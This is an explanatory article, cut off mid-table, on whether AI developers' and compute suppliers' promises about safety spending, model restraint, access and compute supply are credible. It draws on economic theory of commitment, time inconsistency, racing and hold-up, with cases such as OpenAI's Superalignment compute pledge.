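# Credibility of long-term safety and access commitments by AI developers and compute suppliers

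## What do AI developers and compute suppliers promise, and when is a promise credible?

AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, make long-term promises to fund safety research, hold back models that prove too dangerous, and let customers and outside examiners use or inspect their systems. Cloud companies and chipmakers promise the developers compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models. Researchers take jobs, customers build products and governments put off legislation because of these promises. Whether they are wise to rely on a promise depends on whether the company will still have a reason to keep it after they have acted.

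OpenAI made one such promise on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It announced a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's task was to work out within four years how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent, a problem called alignment. OpenAI worded its promise of compute for this work in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the same share would go to the problem of alignment "over the next four years", with many teams contributing.

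A researcher deciding that summer whether to leave a university post for the new team would have wanted to know how much compute it would get and when. If OpenAI held 100 units of capacity on the day of the announcement and 1,000 units four years later (the figures are invented), 20% of what it had secured to date would be 20 units, or 2% of the later total. She could not tell whether the team would have those 20 units from the first day or only by the end of the fourth year. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge as at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. On the invented figures, that would be 200 units by the end of the fourth year, though for a much wider class of work. The original announcement also didn't say how the compute would be measured,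 who would check the figure, or what OpenAI would owe if it fell short.

Governments have made promises with the same gap. In 1950 the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid, declared that countries with especially sound policies would get larger allotments and others smaller ones. It had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's allotment. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the plan was implausible. In OpenAI's case, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the compute.

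### Who promises what to whom

| What the promise covers | Who makes it | Who relies on it | Typical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Developers and their foundations | Researchers, grant recipients, the public | A share of compute, or a sum of money |
| Holding back models | Developers | The public, governments, rival developers | No release above a stated level of danger without stated safeguards |
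| Access to models | Developers | Businesses and researchers that build on a model | Continued service on known terms, or open weights |
| Access for evaluators | Developers | Evaluators and everyone who reads their findings | Early testing, or a place inside the company |
| Supply of compute | Cloud companies and chipmakers | Developers, and through them their customers | Stated capacity for a term of years |

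Promises of spending differ mainly in how much they leave unspecified. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the next year for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs and mental health. Its pledge of $25 billion five months earlier had no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a research fund of the UK AI Security Institute, is much smaller, but it has a named recipient that would notice if the money did not arrive. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, promised in October 2026 to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which shareholders had yet to approve. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), a further 2% was to follow, at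 the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic had yet to announce that baseline, so outsiders could not tell what company value would make the next 2% possible.

Most of developers' promises to hold back models appear in safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models and for the safeguards required at given levels of danger. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes the usual form as an if-then commitment, in which the developer delays a model that has a certain capability until certain safeguards are in place. In the 2024 versions, OpenAI promised to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below for danger after safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause as needed. Google DeepMind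 wrote that it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols". That alternative works much like an escape clause, a term that releases the promisor in stated circumstances.

These conditions all concern the model, but a developer could also make its promise conditional on what its rivals do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains why this may be more powerful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, a promise to cooperate if the other side does can bring about cooperation when an unconditional promise is not enough. Such a promise usually needs the consent of several parties, which makes it harder to arrange than a policy that one company posts on its website.

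Most customers reach a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can change the price or retire the model. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters so that others can run it themselves. The developer cannot take back copies already in circulation, so a promise of access to that model needs no further support. But this permanence is hard to reconcile with a promise to hold back dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment points out that anyone with the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

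Evaluators need a different kind of access. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements with the American and British government testing institutes. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn about the system and later found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach. Embedded evaluation goes further by placing outside assessors inside a developer, with access to its internal systems. Altman promised "employee-like access" for such evaluators in September 2026. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and could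 not see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The phrase "employee-like" also has no agreed meaning that could settle the dispute.

Compute suppliers usually make their promises in signed contracts with individual buyers, who promise something in return. Under a take-or-pay contract, for instance, the buyer pays for agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. The buyer knows what the supplier owes and can go to court over it. The public relies on most of the other promises in the table but can seldom go to court over them.

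### What reliance does to a bargain

Economists call a promise a *credible commitment* if the promisor will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. For example, a developer's promise to run a model for two more years is credible if shutting it down early would mean owing customers more in refunds than the developer would save on servers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) instead defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that its maker will follow through. But people sometimes believe promises they should not, and to avoid that they have to look at the promisor's incentives.

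A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is best for the planner when announced but no longer best when it must be carried out. A developer may honestly plan to delay any model that fails a safety test, then prefer to release it when a rival's launch is a week away. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, retells a case that the economist Branko Horvat reported from a socialist enterprise whose computer centre could not cover its costs. The enterprise's council offered the centre's staff a share in any improvement, and an exceptionally capable new manager then greatly improved the results. The council declared the scheme inapplicable and distributed the surplus as it saw fit, explaining that it had not known the centre could do so well. The centre then began losing money again.

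Relying on a promise also carries risk. A *sunk cost* is spending that the spender cannot recover, such as a developer's electricity bill for a finished training run. Williamson counts as sunk only the part of an investment that the investor could not salvage, so chips are only partly sunk because their owner can resell or reuse them. A *specific investment* is worth much more with one trading partner than with any other. A developer makes one when it rewrites its training software for a single supplier's chips. Its *outside option*, or what it would get if it left the deal, is the value of the capacity it can rent elsewhere minus the cost of rewriting the software. *Hold-up* means using a partner's specific investment to extract better terms after the partner has made it, as when the supplier raises its price at renewal by slightly less than switching would cost the developer. A developer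 that expects this may never adapt its software, and both sides then lose the gains from the adaptation.

A contract could in principle prevent that. But long contracts are always to some degree *incomplete contracts*, meaning they don't specify what happens in every relevant circumstance. A five-year compute agreement, for example, may not cover a new export ban. Williamson quotes a thirty-two-year coal contract in which the Northwest Trading Company and the Nevada Power Company acknowledged this problem. If events they had not provided for made the terms inequitable, they would negotiate for sixty days and then go to arbitration. A coal price more than 10% above or below the market price would count as a hardship.

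The percentage is useful because it is *verifiable*, meaning that either side can prove it to a court or arbitrator. An evaluator who hears over lunch that a developer skipped a safety test knows something important but cannot prove it without a document or a witness. Where proof is unavailable, the parties may still have a *relational contract*, an agreement they keep because both value future dealings, not because a court enforces it. For example, a cloud company might find extra capacity for a developer during a shortage, though it has no duty to, because it hopes the developer will renew its contract.

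### Sincere, able and still willing

People may doubt that a developer or supplier means its promise, will be able to keep it, or will still want to keep it later. These doubts are often confused, but they call for different evidence.

A company's promise can outlast the employment of the people who drafted it, so their sincerity reveals little about who will later control the budget. Leike was an author of the 2023 announcement, and nothing suggests that he did not mean it. By 2024 he had left OpenAI and was claiming that it had not kept the commitment, as The Decoder reported. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) gives character more weight. It argues that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without having to follow through, and that outsiders find it hard to judge performance on complex tasks. It may therefore be more useful to assess a developer's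 trustworthiness outside its explicit promises, partly from how it conducts its ordinary business. This is sensible advice for choosing whom to deal with, but it helps less with a commitment that lasts for years, during which managers, owners and finances can all change.

A promise's credibility also depends on whether the company is able to keep it. A cloud company may badly want to deliver capacity in 2028 but have no power connection for the building. A penalty would not provide that connection, so the buyer has to look at sites, permits, chip orders and the supplier's accounts. OpenAI's pledge was fairly strong on this point because the company promised a share of compute it said it had already secured.

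The theory of credible commitment addresses the remaining question, which is whether a company will be willing to keep its promise. Compute used for alignment research cannot also train the next product or serve paying customers, and it may become more valuable for those uses after the announcement. A company that made its promise sincerely and is able to keep it may therefore become unwilling to do so. Even an insincere company may keep its promise if breaking it would do the company enough harm.

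### Four supports for a promise

Schelling's essay, which later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), begins with the paradox that a bargainer may gain power over others by binding himself. His example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller would not believe him if he merely announced that $16,000 was his limit. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can see that he really will not pay it.

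The buyer in this story binds himself to win, and a company could use the same ability for extortion. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, was more interested in cooperation. He separates credible threats, which one side uses to seize an advantage over a rival first, from credible commitments, which both sides make to safeguard their relationship, and he considers commitments arguably the more fundamental subject. One can draw four supports for a promise from the two economists' work: reputation, something of value that the promisor would forfeit, control that the promisor hands to someone else, and outside enforcement. Reputation was the only one of these visible in OpenAI's 2023 announcement.

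A promisor that will need to be trusted again has a reason to protect its reputation. Schelling notes that this works only if outsiders can learn both the original position and the final outcome. A pledge without a measure doesn't meet that condition. He also recommends dividing a large promise into small ones. If two parties each agree to give the Red Cross a million dollars provided the other does, they can pay in small consecutive contributions and never risk more than one at a time. A developer could similarly allot and report its safety compute each quarter. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. A company that expects the AI race to end in three years may not be patient. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford says he thinks companies take the reputational stakes seriously while governments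 and the public are watching, but can withdraw for any reason with minimal immediate repercussions. His example is Google, which renounced AI for weapons and surveillance in 2018 and removed the commitment in 2025.

A promisor can also back a promise with what economists call a hostage, something of value that it forfeits if it breaks the promise. A hostage does not depend on an audience in the same way. Williamson considers a supplier that must build special equipment to serve one buyer. If the buyer can cancel without penalty, the supplier either charges more to cover the risk or uses less efficient general-purpose equipment. A buyer who posts a hostage equal to the value the supplier could not salvage gets a better price, which makes up for the expense of posting it. A developer that puts down a large deposit before a cloud company builds a data centre is in much the same position as this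 buyer.

Whoever holds a hostage may prefer keeping it to seeing the promise fulfilled, so a supplier holding one might provoke a breach or overstate what it invested. For this reason, Williamson advises a king who cherishes two daughters equally and must hand one over as a sign of good faith to send the ugly one, whom the other side has less reason to keep. Schelling noted another weakness in his house buyer's bet, which is that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to have the bet called off.

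A promisor can also give someone else control over the decision. Schelling's buyer might send an agent with orders to pay $16,000 and no more, from a board that cannot meet again for months. In AI, the promisor may give up control over money, a model's release or what outsiders can read. Apollo Research, for example, is to publish two reports on its work inside OpenAI. Under the terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has thus given up only part of its control over the findings. A company's legal form may also transfer less control than it seems to. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors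 must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, but the directors still decide how to balance them. Outsiders are not automatically reliable either, and *Conditional Recall* warns that mediators may themselves behave strategically.

Courts and regulators supply the remaining support. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling argues that this right gives a firm the power to make a promise, because nobody lends to or contracts with a firm that can walk away. Williamson thought that economists and lawyers expected too much of courts, which handle complex disputes badly. In his view, businesses mostly settle matters between themselves and keep the law as a last resort. Many AI promises lack even that last resort. The White House accord that several technology chiefs signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls, an external auditor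 and an independent committee, but The National reported that it was billed as only "morally binding". Wildeford still sees an indirect route to the courts. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do, so a voluntary safety practice that becomes common in the industry can become evidence against a developer that neglects it.

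## Why does a sincere safety promise become hard to keep?

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government that shares its citizens' goals, understands the economy and weighs every future effect of its decisions generally does worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than it would if it had to follow a rule. This is because people decide what to do today partly by predicting what the government will do tomorrow. The same reasoning explains how a developer can abandon a safety promise without having lied about it or changed its goals.

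### The best plan and the believable plan

Patents are a simple example. To encourage inventions, a government promises inventors a temporary monopoly, and the inventors spend money on research. Once an invention exists, the government would do better to cancel the patent and let everyone make the product, since the research is already finished. But inventors who expect the patent to be cancelled won't do the research in the first place. Hardly anyone would recommend cancelling patents this way, yet Kydland and Prescott thought that governments used the same reasoning to manage inflation and unemployment.

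Their general version has two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how good the result is for society. The public's early decision, x₁, depends partly on the policy it expects later. If the government could fix π₂ in advance, its best choice would satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The sum on the left is the total effect on S of a small change in the later policy. It includes the direct effect, the effect through what the public does in the second period, and the effect through what the public did earlier because it expected that policy (the part that begins with ∂x₁/∂π₂). By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so a government that chooses afresh drops that last effect and ends up with a different policy. Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if it is the best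 choice in every period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that the government will choose in the same way later. People can therefore believe a consistent policy, but it is the best policy only if expectations about π₂ don't affect x₁, or if their effect on x₁ makes no difference to S.

An incentive to break a promise can do harm even when nobody is fooled. In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected, so the government has a reason to create more inflation than people expect. People understand this and expect the inflation. The country ends up with rising prices and the same unemployment it would have had if the government had been required to keep prices stable. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even though their policymaker takes the whole future into account. It happens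 because nothing makes a later policymaker count the effect that its choice has already had through people's expectations.

Suppose that every January an AI developer announces a safety programme that it will have to pay for in December (the figures in this example are invented). If people believe the announcement, the developer gains 50 over the year, because researchers join for less pay, investors accept a lower return, cautious customers sign up and legislators leave the industry alone. The programme costs 40. By December the developer already has the 50, so it can run the programme and end the year with 10, or cancel and keep all 50. Anyone who works this out in January will ignore the announcement, and the developer will gain nothing. It would do better if it were unable to cancel, because people would then believe the announcement and it would end the year with 10.

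The government that Kydland and Prescott describe shares its citizens' aims. A developer has more reason than that government to break its promise, because it also has aims of its own and other people would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model.

A developer might also drop a promise because it has learned something, for example that a safeguard doesn't work, which is different from time inconsistency. One test is whether the developer would have been willing to write the exception into its original promise. It could have included an exception for safeguards that prove useless without losing anyone's trust, but if the promise had allowed it to change course once it had hired the researchers, they would have stayed away. A change in what rivals are doing is harder to classify, which is one reason people disagree about Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

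### Whose costs are sunk

By December, the people who relied on the promise have acted on it in ways they cannot undo. The researcher has given up her university post, the investor has handed over the money, the customer has rewritten its software around the developer's model, and the legislators have let a session pass without a bill. Each of them had more leverage in January, when they could still have said no.

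Investors, researchers, customers and legislators lose their leverage over a developer at different speeds. An investor pays up front and then has little leverage until the developer needs to raise more. A researcher can stop work at any time, although she may not get her old job back. A customer that pays monthly can leave at the end of the month, unless leaving would mean rewriting its software again. Legislators can always return to a bill, but they need time and a majority. So when a developer has just raised enough money for several years and its country's parliament has just decided against regulation, it has less to gain from its safety promises than it did a few months earlier.

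The promisor's own sunk costs should not sway a rational decision about whether to keep the promise, though people sometimes take them as a sign of commitment. A developer may point out that it has already spent $100 million on safety, but that money is gone whether or not it continues. What the money bought may still matter. If the developer now has a working system for testing models, the next test will be cheaper, which is a good reason to continue.

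A fixed compute bill that is not yet due can make a promised delay unaffordable, even though the developer owes the same amount whether or not it delays. This happens when the developer can't pay the bill without revenue from the model it promised to delay. Suppose it has 20 in cash and owes a cloud company 50 in December. Releasing the model now would bring in 60 by then, and delaying it would bring in only 10. If the developer delays, it will have only 30 to pay the 50, so it risks insolvency as well as losing sales.

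### What reputation can support

The example so far treats each year as the last. A developer that expects to hire, raise money and sell again next January has something to lose by cancelling the programme in December. Let V be the value per period of being trusted. In the example, V is 10 a year, the 50 that trust brings minus the 40 that the programme costs. Let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, here 40. Let δ be the weight the developer gives to the next period compared with this one, so at δ = 0.9 a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

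If people never trust the developer again after a breach, it loses δV next year, δ²V the year after, and so on. These losses add up to δV/(1 − δ), so the developer keeps its promise if

G ≤ δV/(1 − δ).

With V = 10 and δ = 0.9, the developer will pay up to 90 to protect its reputation, so it keeps the programme, which costs 40. At δ = 0.6 the limit is only 15, so it cancels. The threshold is δ = 0.8, where the limit is exactly 40.

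This condition optimistically assumes that outsiders will discover any breach and never forgive it. If they have only a 50% chance of discovering a single breach, the expected loss at δ = 0.9 falls from 90 to 45, which is barely enough to deter it. If they are certain to discover it but forgive it after three years, the loss is about 24, and the developer cancels. New investors and customers who never heard of the original promise have much the same effect as forgiveness.

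δ can be low because a developer is impatient, or because its trust may be worth nothing next year. Suppose a developer values next year's money at 95% of this year's but sees a 37% chance that someone will have won the AI race by then. If the developer has won, it may no longer need anyone's trust, and if it has lost, it may have no business to protect. If V is zero in both cases, the effective weight is 0.95 times the 63% chance that the race is still open, or about 0.6. A developer that expects the race to be decided soon therefore acts as if δ were low, even if its leaders are patient. The gain from breaking a promise may also rise, because a few months' lead is worth most near the end of the race. A developer that expects a long and profitable future in a competitive market has more reason to keep its promises.

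*Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) applies the same comparison to informal agreements in repeated dealings within and between firms. It finds that bringing an activity inside the firm changes each side's temptation to renege, and therefore the best informal agreement they can sustain. This matters for where safety research takes place. A developer that promises compute to its own safety team still owns the chips and can quickly reassign them. If it has already transferred a year's money to an outside institute, it can break its promise only by withholding the next payment. But an outside institute may find it harder to get access to the models it wants to study.

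Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that when no court enforces an agreement, it must be self-enforcing, which limits how much one side can promise to pay the other. The developer with δ = 0.6 could not credibly promise a programme that costs 40, but it could promise one that costs 15, provided that being trusted was still worth 10 a year under the smaller programme. So a modest safety promise may be worth more to the people relying on it than an ambitious one. Levin also considers an agent who alone knows how costly effort is at any given time. The best self-enforcing contract may then require the same inefficient level of effort whatever the cost. A fixed share of compute for safety is similarly crude. It will be too small in some months and too large in others, but a developer cannot escape it by claiming to have a bad month.

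### Promises in a race

What a developer gains by breaking a safety promise depends mostly on its rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take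 part and hope to win.

In this model, a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. A developer therefore has a selfish reason to want a binding commitment, but wanting one doesn't make its promise binding. If it can still change its mind after its rivals have slowed down, it faces the December decision again, with a lead now within reach.

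Rivals might not slow down much in any case. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose what share of their compute to use for making models more capable. The earlier a lab finishes, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. In Gan's scenario, which is illustrative and does not estimate the real risk, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 6%.

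But a voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold. Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period. At the slower pace, one more month of delay would reduce it by 0.0025. That is enough for the three labs jointly, but a lab deciding for itself would want a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. This is partly because the lab counts only the third of the hazard that comes from its own work, but mostly because waiting would lower its chance of winning the prize, which accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083.

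Gan and Bueno de Mesquita's group also differ on how rivals react when one lab holds back. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab has at stake apart from the prize, and speed up if it is worth less. They match a larger slowdown only partly. A developer that says its restraint will set an example is therefore assuming that the prize is large enough for rivals to follow, and nobody knows how large it is.

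*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. In every round a team acts either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which costs nothing and lets it move faster by a factor s. A team that has acted unsafely may lose everything in a disaster. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned the most. If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones once the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, or about 33%. But unsafe behaviour prevails until the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%, so between those two levels the teams end up acting unsafely even though they would all be better off acting safely. The paper also shows that penalties can change these incentives.

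Punishing every unsafe act would help in that range, but it would also hold teams back when the risk is below 33% and both gain from moving fast. Han and colleagues therefore let the teams choose whether to commit. A pledge to act safely takes effect only if both teams make it, and a team that declines can take risks without punishment. A team that pledges and then cuts corners is slowed down, either by its partner, which also loses some speed, or by an outside institution. With these penalties, voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races the researchers considered.

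The result supports only pledges backed by penalties. In the model, a team can pledge safety and then cut corners, exploiting teams that act safely only under an agreement. The penalty is meant to make that strategy unprofitable. The model assumes that someone can detect the breach and slow the offender down, but no developer can simply slow a rival's research. A bond or a fine might work instead. The 33% figure sums only the teams' own payoffs, so a disaster that harmed bystanders could make unsafe development undesirable at a much lower risk.

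A different approach is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, AI firms promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to an earlier model of a race in which safety slows a firm down and the fastest firm wins. The winner's level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the probability of avoiding disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities, that level equals the leader's advantage divided by the firms' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. An enmity of 0.8 means that a firm considers a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster.

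Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8 (these inputs are invented, but the formulas are those of Bova and colleagues). Safety is then 0.25, so the probability of disaster is 75%. Now suppose every firm pledges 80% of the prize to causes they all rather like, so that they consider the donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing matters much less, because most of the prize goes to those causes whoever wins. Effective enmity falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.19, which is less than the leader's advantage, so the leader can choose complete safety. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.84, even though it gives away most of the prize, and a loser's rises from 0.05 to 0.68.

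Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining a windfall clause before a leader has emerged, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. Firms that later learn who is ahead seldom want to withdraw. The researchers take this as evidence that the pledges are credible, but it covers only the period before anyone has won. The winner owes the donation after the race, when it has already benefited from its rivals' caution. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A windfall clause could make the race safer if firms believed the winner would pay, but Kydland and Prescott's argument calls such promises to pay later into question.

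### When safety pays for itself

Sometimes a developer loses no money by keeping its promise, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. If the tests that cost 40 in December also bring in 45 from customers who want a reliable product, cancelling them gains the developer nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It also points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. For example, a bank that uses an AI agent to make payments will care a great deal about whether the agent sends money to the wrong account.

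Customers restore a developer's incentive to keep a safety promise when they, like a bank, would suffer the loss themselves, notice it quickly and be able to move to another developer. Those conditions don't hold when a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the model's customers would not be victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious competitor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that developers neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are weaker evidence than spending figures would be, but they concern the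 kind of testing that customers have least reason to pay for.

Accidents can also hurt the developer directly. If cancelling a safety programme saves 40 and raises the probability of a serious accident by two percentage points, the developer should keep it as long as the accident would cost the developer more than 2,000. Only its own losses count, such as damages, lost sales and a lower share price. A company worth 1,000 can lose at most 1,000, however much harm it does to others, so it would still gain financially by cancelling the programme.

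Even profit-seeking firms may hold back if the danger to themselves is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, a firm will slow down for a while even against a rival that always races. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down together are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. Both firms prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring that about by itself. In one numerical example, a firm that slows down and then resumes racing against a rival that never stops earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if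 it races throughout.

These results are more hopeful than Gan's mainly because the firms can respond to each other. Gan's labs choose one share of compute for the whole period, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can go slowly for as long as the other does and race if it stops. This is the reputation condition again, with a rival in place of the public, and it has similar requirements. The firms are more likely to hold back if they are patient, and less likely to if each can hide its latest models for a time, since a firm could then build a lead before its rival noticed. Their beliefs about the risk also matter, because a developer that sincerely thinks a disaster is very unlikely will not slow down to avoid one.

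If a developer breaks a safety promise, its staff may resign, and they can do so sooner than customers or courts can act. The threat of resignation protects the promise only if staff would find out about the breach, have good jobs to go to, and be expensive to replace. But the people who care most about a safety promise are often those who do the safety work, and a developer that has decided to cut that work may not mind losing them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that major labs closed safety teams to shed the "alignment tax", the computing power and time that safety takes from development. If so, resignations from those teams would have saved the labs money. The engineers who train the next model have more leverage. If cancelling a safety programme saves 40 and replacing the engineers who would resign over it costs 60, the developer will keep the programme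 if it expects them to resign. Engineers who would lose valuable unvested shares by resigning may stay, and a developer that knows this can discount their threat.

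## How does dependence on one supplier lead to hold-up?

A supplier can hold up a developer that has adapted its software to the supplier's chips, using that dependence to demand better terms. The developer is in a similar position to an engineer who has to put up with more from her employer because she would lose valuable unvested shares by resigning.

### A worthwhile investment that nobody makes

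Suppose a developer can spend 60 on adapting its software to one supplier's chips (the figures are invented). The adapted software would be worth 100 on those chips, a net gain of 40, but only 10 on any other supplier's. The two companies have no binding agreement on price, so they will bargain over it after the developer has spent the money.

By then the developer's outside option is worth 10. Staying is worth 100, so the companies gain 90 by continuing to deal with each other. If they split that gain evenly, the developer gets 10 + 45 = 55, which is 5 less than the 60 it has spent. A developer that works this out in advance won't adapt its software, and the supplier won't earn its 45.

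The supplier would do better if it could commit to leaving the developer with 75, because the developer would then invest and the supplier would keep 25. But once the developer has spent the 60, the supplier can get 45 by renegotiating. The same problem arises when a developer announces a safety programme in January and cancels it in December, except that here the developer is the one relying on the promise.

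An even split is fairly generous to the developer, since a supplier that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would leave it with barely more than 10. Under an even split, the developer receives the average of its software's value on the supplier's chips and its value on other chips, so it would invest if the software were worth more than 20 on other chips.

The developer might also choose worse software that runs on any supplier's chips. Suppose this portable software costs 30 and is worth 60 on the current supplier's chips and 50 on others. The developer would again receive 55, but its profit would be 25. It would choose the portable software, even though the two companies together would gain 30 instead of 40.

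### How much a partner can take

Competition between suppliers doesn't prevent hold-up if that competition ends once the buyer commits to one. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains this with a printing press that its owner leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved it elsewhere, it would be worth only $1,000 a day.

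The press earns $3,000 a day more than its running costs and its value elsewhere combined. Economists call this excess a *quasi-rent*. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day for the press, the first can cut its payment to just above that and take almost $2,000 a day from the owner. If there is no second publisher, it can take almost the whole $3,000.

A company that has built a data centre for one large developer is in the same position as the press owner. It owes its lenders the same amount whatever rent the developer pays. If the power supply and cooling suit only that developer's machines, other tenants may offer much less. The developer could use the same excuse as the publisher in Klein and colleagues' example, that business is bad and it cannot keep paying the old rent.

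The press owner can also hold up the publisher, because a newspaper has to come out the next morning. He might demand more money by claiming that the press has broken down or needs maintenance, and the publisher would find it hard to prove that he was lying. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't. Books can be printed later, by a press anywhere in the country. A developer in the middle of a training run is more like a newspaper publisher than a book publisher.

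A long contract that fixes the price may not prevent hold-up, because a partner can use the threat of delay even when the contract is clear. Klein and colleagues report that almost three years after Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, the courts still had not decided the lawsuits, and customers who settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts entitled them to. They add that this would not count as opportunism if, as the economist Paul Joskow argued, the parties had expected to share the risk.

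A fixed price also gives little protection if the contract doesn't fully describe what the buyer is paying for. A cloud company bound to a price per hour could still deliver capacity late or give its newest chips to someone else. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects reasons for such gaps. People cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they plan to renegotiate when they know more. One party may also keep quiet about a risk because raising it would reveal something that weakens its position. For example, a cloud company that privately expects a power shortage has little reason to suggest a clause covering one.

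### Who depends on whom

| Who has invested | What they invested in | Who can hold them up | How |
|---|---|---|---|
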